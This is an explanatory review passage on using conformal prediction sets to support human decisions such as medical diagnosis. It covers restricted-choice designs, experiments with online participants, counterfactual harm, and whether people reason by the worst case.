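When a hospital passes a case to a doctor, it can include the prediction set, either as advice or as a list from which the doctor must pick a diagnosis. Researchers have tested both designs, mostly on everyday tasks such as naming the object in a distorted photograph. In most of these tests, the sets made people more accurate, though sometimes still less accurate than the model alone.

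### Why fewer options can help

A doctor who receives advice has to judge when the model deserves trust, and people often find this hard. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, study restricted choice as a way around the problem. The doctor no longer decides whether to trust the set and only has to tell its members apart. The drawback is that the doctor is certain to be wrong whenever the set omits the true diagnosis. So

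accuracy = coverage × success rate when the set contains the truth.

Larger sets raise the coverage but usually lower the success rate, because they give the doctor more diagnoses to confuse. In an invented example, a typical doctor is right 100%, 92%, 84% and 76% of the time when given sets of one, two, three and four diagnoses that contain the truth. A strong doctor's rates are 100%, 97%, 95% and 93%, and a weak doctor's are 100%, 80%, 65% and 50%. If every patient's set has the same size, the overall accuracy is as follows.

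| Diagnoses in the set | Coverage | Typical doctor | Strong doctor | Weak doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 74% |
| 3 | 97% | 81% | 92% | 63% |
| 4 (no restriction) | 100% | 76% | 93% | 50% |

The typical doctor is most accurate with sets of two, more so than the model (80%) or the same doctor unaided (76%). The strong doctor should work without restriction, and the weak doctor should leave the decision to the model.

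### Tuning the sets to the person

The hospital doesn't know these success rates in advance, so it has to try different coverage levels to find the best one. With m calibration cases, there are only m cutoffs to try, but testing each one separately would take many patients. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed up the search with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. They assume that a person who finds the right label in a set would also have found it in any smaller set that still contained it, and that a person who misses the right label when the set contains it would also have missed it in any larger set.

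One answer then gives information about many levels. Suppose a doctor sees {Pneumonia, COVID-19} and correctly picks COVID-19. At any lower coverage level, the doctor would have been right if the set still contained COVID-19 and wrong if it didn't. The search starts in the middle of the remaining levels, so each answer gives the result for about half of them. The guaranteed limit on the accuracy lost during the search grows with the square root of log m, compared with the square root of m for a standard search.

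Nobody can check this assumption directly, because someone who has answered a case with one set can't answer it afresh with another. But even when Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez violated the assumption by scrambling the recorded results so that set size no longer predicted success on any image, their search found a level only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) proves that conformal sets, even at the best level, are in general suboptimal for average accuracy when people must choose from the set. Suppose a patient has pneumonia with probability 0.5, COVID-19 with probability 0.3 and lung opacity with probability 0.2, and the doctor often confuses the first two. If the doctor picks correctly 60% of the time when {Pneumonia, COVID-19} contains the true diagnosis, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.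 If that rate is 95% for {Pneumonia, Lung Opacity}, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%. A cutoff on the model's probabilities can never produce this better set, because it would include COVID-19 before the less likely lung opacity.

### A large test of restricted choice

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online to sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, truck or oven. The participants made 194,407 predictions. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%. The researchers collected answers for every set that a conformal method could produce with their classifier and calibration images, so they could compare all coverage levels afterwards.

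Some participants had to choose from the prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and name a different category. The first group was more accurate at every competitive coverage level. When the set contained the correct category, people were also more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy images, where set size made little difference.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the advantage of restricting people to the set by looking at people who could choose answers outside it. These people gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one more often than they gave the right answer when the set omitted it. This explanation is incomplete because some of the wrong answers were also in the set, so restricting the choice would not have prevented them. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

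The result depends on the sets being reliable. In the restricted design, accuracy cannot exceed coverage. The kidney disease models described earlier had coverage of 22% to 25% at a new hospital, so a doctor who had to choose from their sets would have been right at most a quarter of the time, however skilled. A doctor free to ignore the sets could have done better. The photographs in the experiment came from the same source as the calibration images, so the participants did not face this problem.

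### A randomised trial of sets as advice

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which people could ignore the set. The researchers assigned 450 people to nine groups of 50, one for each combination of three tasks and three kinds of help: no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set. They matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists and told participants the coverage.

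The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Task | Mean conformal set size | Model's own accuracy | Conformal set against no help | Conformal set against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 1.68 | 83.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 2.49 | 67.2% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
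| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 1.82 | 91.1% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets improved accuracy in all six comparisons, with p-values of 0.02 or less. However, the researchers departed from their plan by replacing one dataset and using a different statistical test. They used one-sided tests for accuracy, but doubling the p-values would still give about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.002 for the comparisons with three labels.

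An effect size of 0.4 can still be a modest gain. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels, while the model alone would have scored 67.2%. The model also did better than every group on the Wikipedia task, but worse than every group on photographs. If accuracy were the only goal, it would have been better to automate the emotion and Wikipedia tasks.

The trial also had no group that saw only the model's top label. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single label, and such a set differs from a top label only in signalling that the model is confident. Some of the benefit may therefore come from confident single answers. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had earlier compared sets with top labels, but they chose the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the top label was wrong, as Cresswell and colleagues point out. *Multi-Round Human-AI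 Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), however, cites earlier work as showing that sets can improve accuracy over single-label advice.

Neither large experiment used specialists. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) mentions one study closer to medical practice, in which Jain and colleagues gave doctors and nurses a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. The tool improved the diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases.

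More recent papers still rely on these experiments. In 2026, Prinster and colleagues cited studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that sets help people, and wrote that the practical impact of conformal methods lags behind their technical progress. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the set to select which experts' answers to combine for each image. Their method did better than simpler ways of selecting experts, but they tested it in simulations using labels people had already given. The classifiers in the human experiments are much weaker than current models. A better model produces more sets with one label, which should help people more, but it also leaves them less room to improve on the model's answers.

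### Time, trust and unequal benefit

Prediction sets did not reliably save time. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people with conformal sets were fastest on two tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only on the Wikipedia task. On the emotion task, the group without help was fastest. The time people spend reading a set can cancel the time they save by considering fewer labels.

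Participants chose a label from the conformal set in 95%, 92% and 99% of trials on the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With three-label lists, the shares were 97%, 94% and 99%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the set's size may help people judge when to trust it. But similar averages don't show that people rejected the sets that lacked the correct label. With 92% coverage, someone could reject the set in exactly 8% of trials even though it contained the correct label each time.

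Conformal sets also improved accuracy least on images and sentences with large sets, which were hard for unaided people as well as for the model. In a second round with 150 more people, the researchers replaced the photograph classifier with one that was right only 61.1% of the time, and conformal sets lost much of their benefit.

The photograph classifier was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people shown its sets tended to identify these objects less accurately than people without help. If a medical model were equally poor at recognising one disease, its sets could make doctors worse at diagnosing it.

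*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies this problem with simulated users. One of them always picks the true label if the set contains it, so its accuracy for each class equals the coverage for that class. If sets with 90% coverage overall contain the truth for only 40% of patients with a rare disease, even this user would correctly diagnose only 40% of those patients when restricted to labels in the set. In the simulation, an adjusted conformal score raised the lowest class accuracies and slightly lowered the highest.

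### When the set removes a right answer

Average accuracy can rise even while some patients lose a correct diagnosis. Straitouri and colleagues call it counterfactual harm when a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system.

The typical doctor from earlier sees 1,000 patients and would diagnose 760 correctly alone. With sets of two, 80 sets omit the true diagnosis. Suppose the doctor would have been right about 50 of those 80 patients alone. Among the other 920, the doctor would have been right about 710 alone and is right about 846 with the sets. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the restriction corrects 136 errors and causes 50, so the rate of harm is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

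A hospital can estimate this rate before it introduces the system. It takes past cases with the true diagnosis and the doctor's unaided answer, and counts those where the doctor was right but the set would have omitted the true diagnosis. This count never rises as the sets grow, so Straitouri and colleagues can use conformal risk control to limit the rate, counting each harmful case as a loss of 1. With a 1% limit, at most nine of 999 past cases may be harmful, or none of 99. Sets with 99% coverage would also keep harm within this limit, because only a miss can cause it. But they may be larger than necessary, because coverage also depends on misses in cases that the doctor would have got wrong anyway, which the count of harmful cases ignores.

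Limiting harm can reduce accuracy. In the example, sets of three omit the correct diagnosis for 30 patients. If the doctor would have been right about 20 of them without a set, harm falls to 2% and accuracy falls from 85% to 81%. Unless it mixed set sizes, the hospital could keep harm below 1% only by showing the full list, which would return accuracy to 76%.

Straitouri and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and harm using the answers from the large restricted-choice experiment and an older dataset of 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. For the older dataset, they simulated how people would answer with a set. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. On the harder images, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm, but the researchers note that settings with harm close to 1% had the highest accuracy. Staying within the limit on those images may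 therefore reduce accuracy only slightly if the hospital has enough data to calibrate precisely. On easier images, the trade-off was minimal.

These estimates depend on counterfactual monotonicity. A weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, is that smaller sets containing the truth raise the chance of success on average. Under this assumption, some doctors who would be right alone could be wrong with a set that contains the truth, as long as enough others improve. The rate of harm could then be anywhere from the 5% calculated above to 26%. The upper bound adds the 21% of patients whose sets contain the truth but whom the doctor would misdiagnose alone.

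A trial of the system would narrow this range. The doctor makes only 74 errors with sets that contain the truth, so harm could not exceed 12.4% even if all 74 were new. But the hospital would have to let doctors use the sets on real or past cases to learn this.

All these calculations count every lost diagnosis equally, however serious the error. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that future work weight errors by their consequences. They also warn that a limit on average harm can hide large differences between demographic groups.

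### Does anyone choose by the worst case?

Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use a set, some based on what people have reported doing. In Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling study, which had about 1,000 possible labels, some participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set. Others looked at the set first and used it to narrow their options. Some also seemed to trust labels outside the set that were similar to those in it, as a person might pick one breed of dog after seeing a list of others.

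People with different levels of skill can get very different accuracy from the same prediction sets. On the emotion task in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the three-label lists contained the right answer 94.4% of the time. Picking a label at random from each list would have given an accuracy of 31.5%, and always picking the right label when it was listed would have given 94.4%. Participants were 55.4% accurate, so they must have used their own understanding of the comments as well as the lists.

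None of these accuracy experiments can show whether people follow maximin. Participants earned more for right answers, and all wrong answers counted the same, so each answer had a loss of 0 or 1. If a set has two or more labels, every answer has a worst-case loss of 1, so any choice is consistent with maximin. A set's only label is the maximin choice, but anyone who trusts the set would choose it too.

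The closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' interviews with clinicians, which Hullman and colleagues summarise. Some clinicians would use a set to rule out critical conditions that make a treatment dangerous. This resembles worst-case reasoning, but it doesn't always lead to the maximin action. A doctor who sees {Normal, Pneumonia} might reject sending the patient home because pneumonia is on the list, then prescribe antibiotics, whereas maximin would select further testing.

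Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing people's choices with the choices each strategy would lead to. Using the X-ray table, researchers could tell participants that the set {Normal, Pneumonia} is certain to contain the diagnosis and pay them according to the original losses. Testing never has the lowest expected loss for this set, so participants who still ordered a test would be following a more cautious rule, which could be maximin or minimax regret. Researchers could distinguish these two rules by adding 6 to every action's loss for pneumonia, as in the earlier example of a more dangerous strain, because only participants following maximin would switch to antibiotics.
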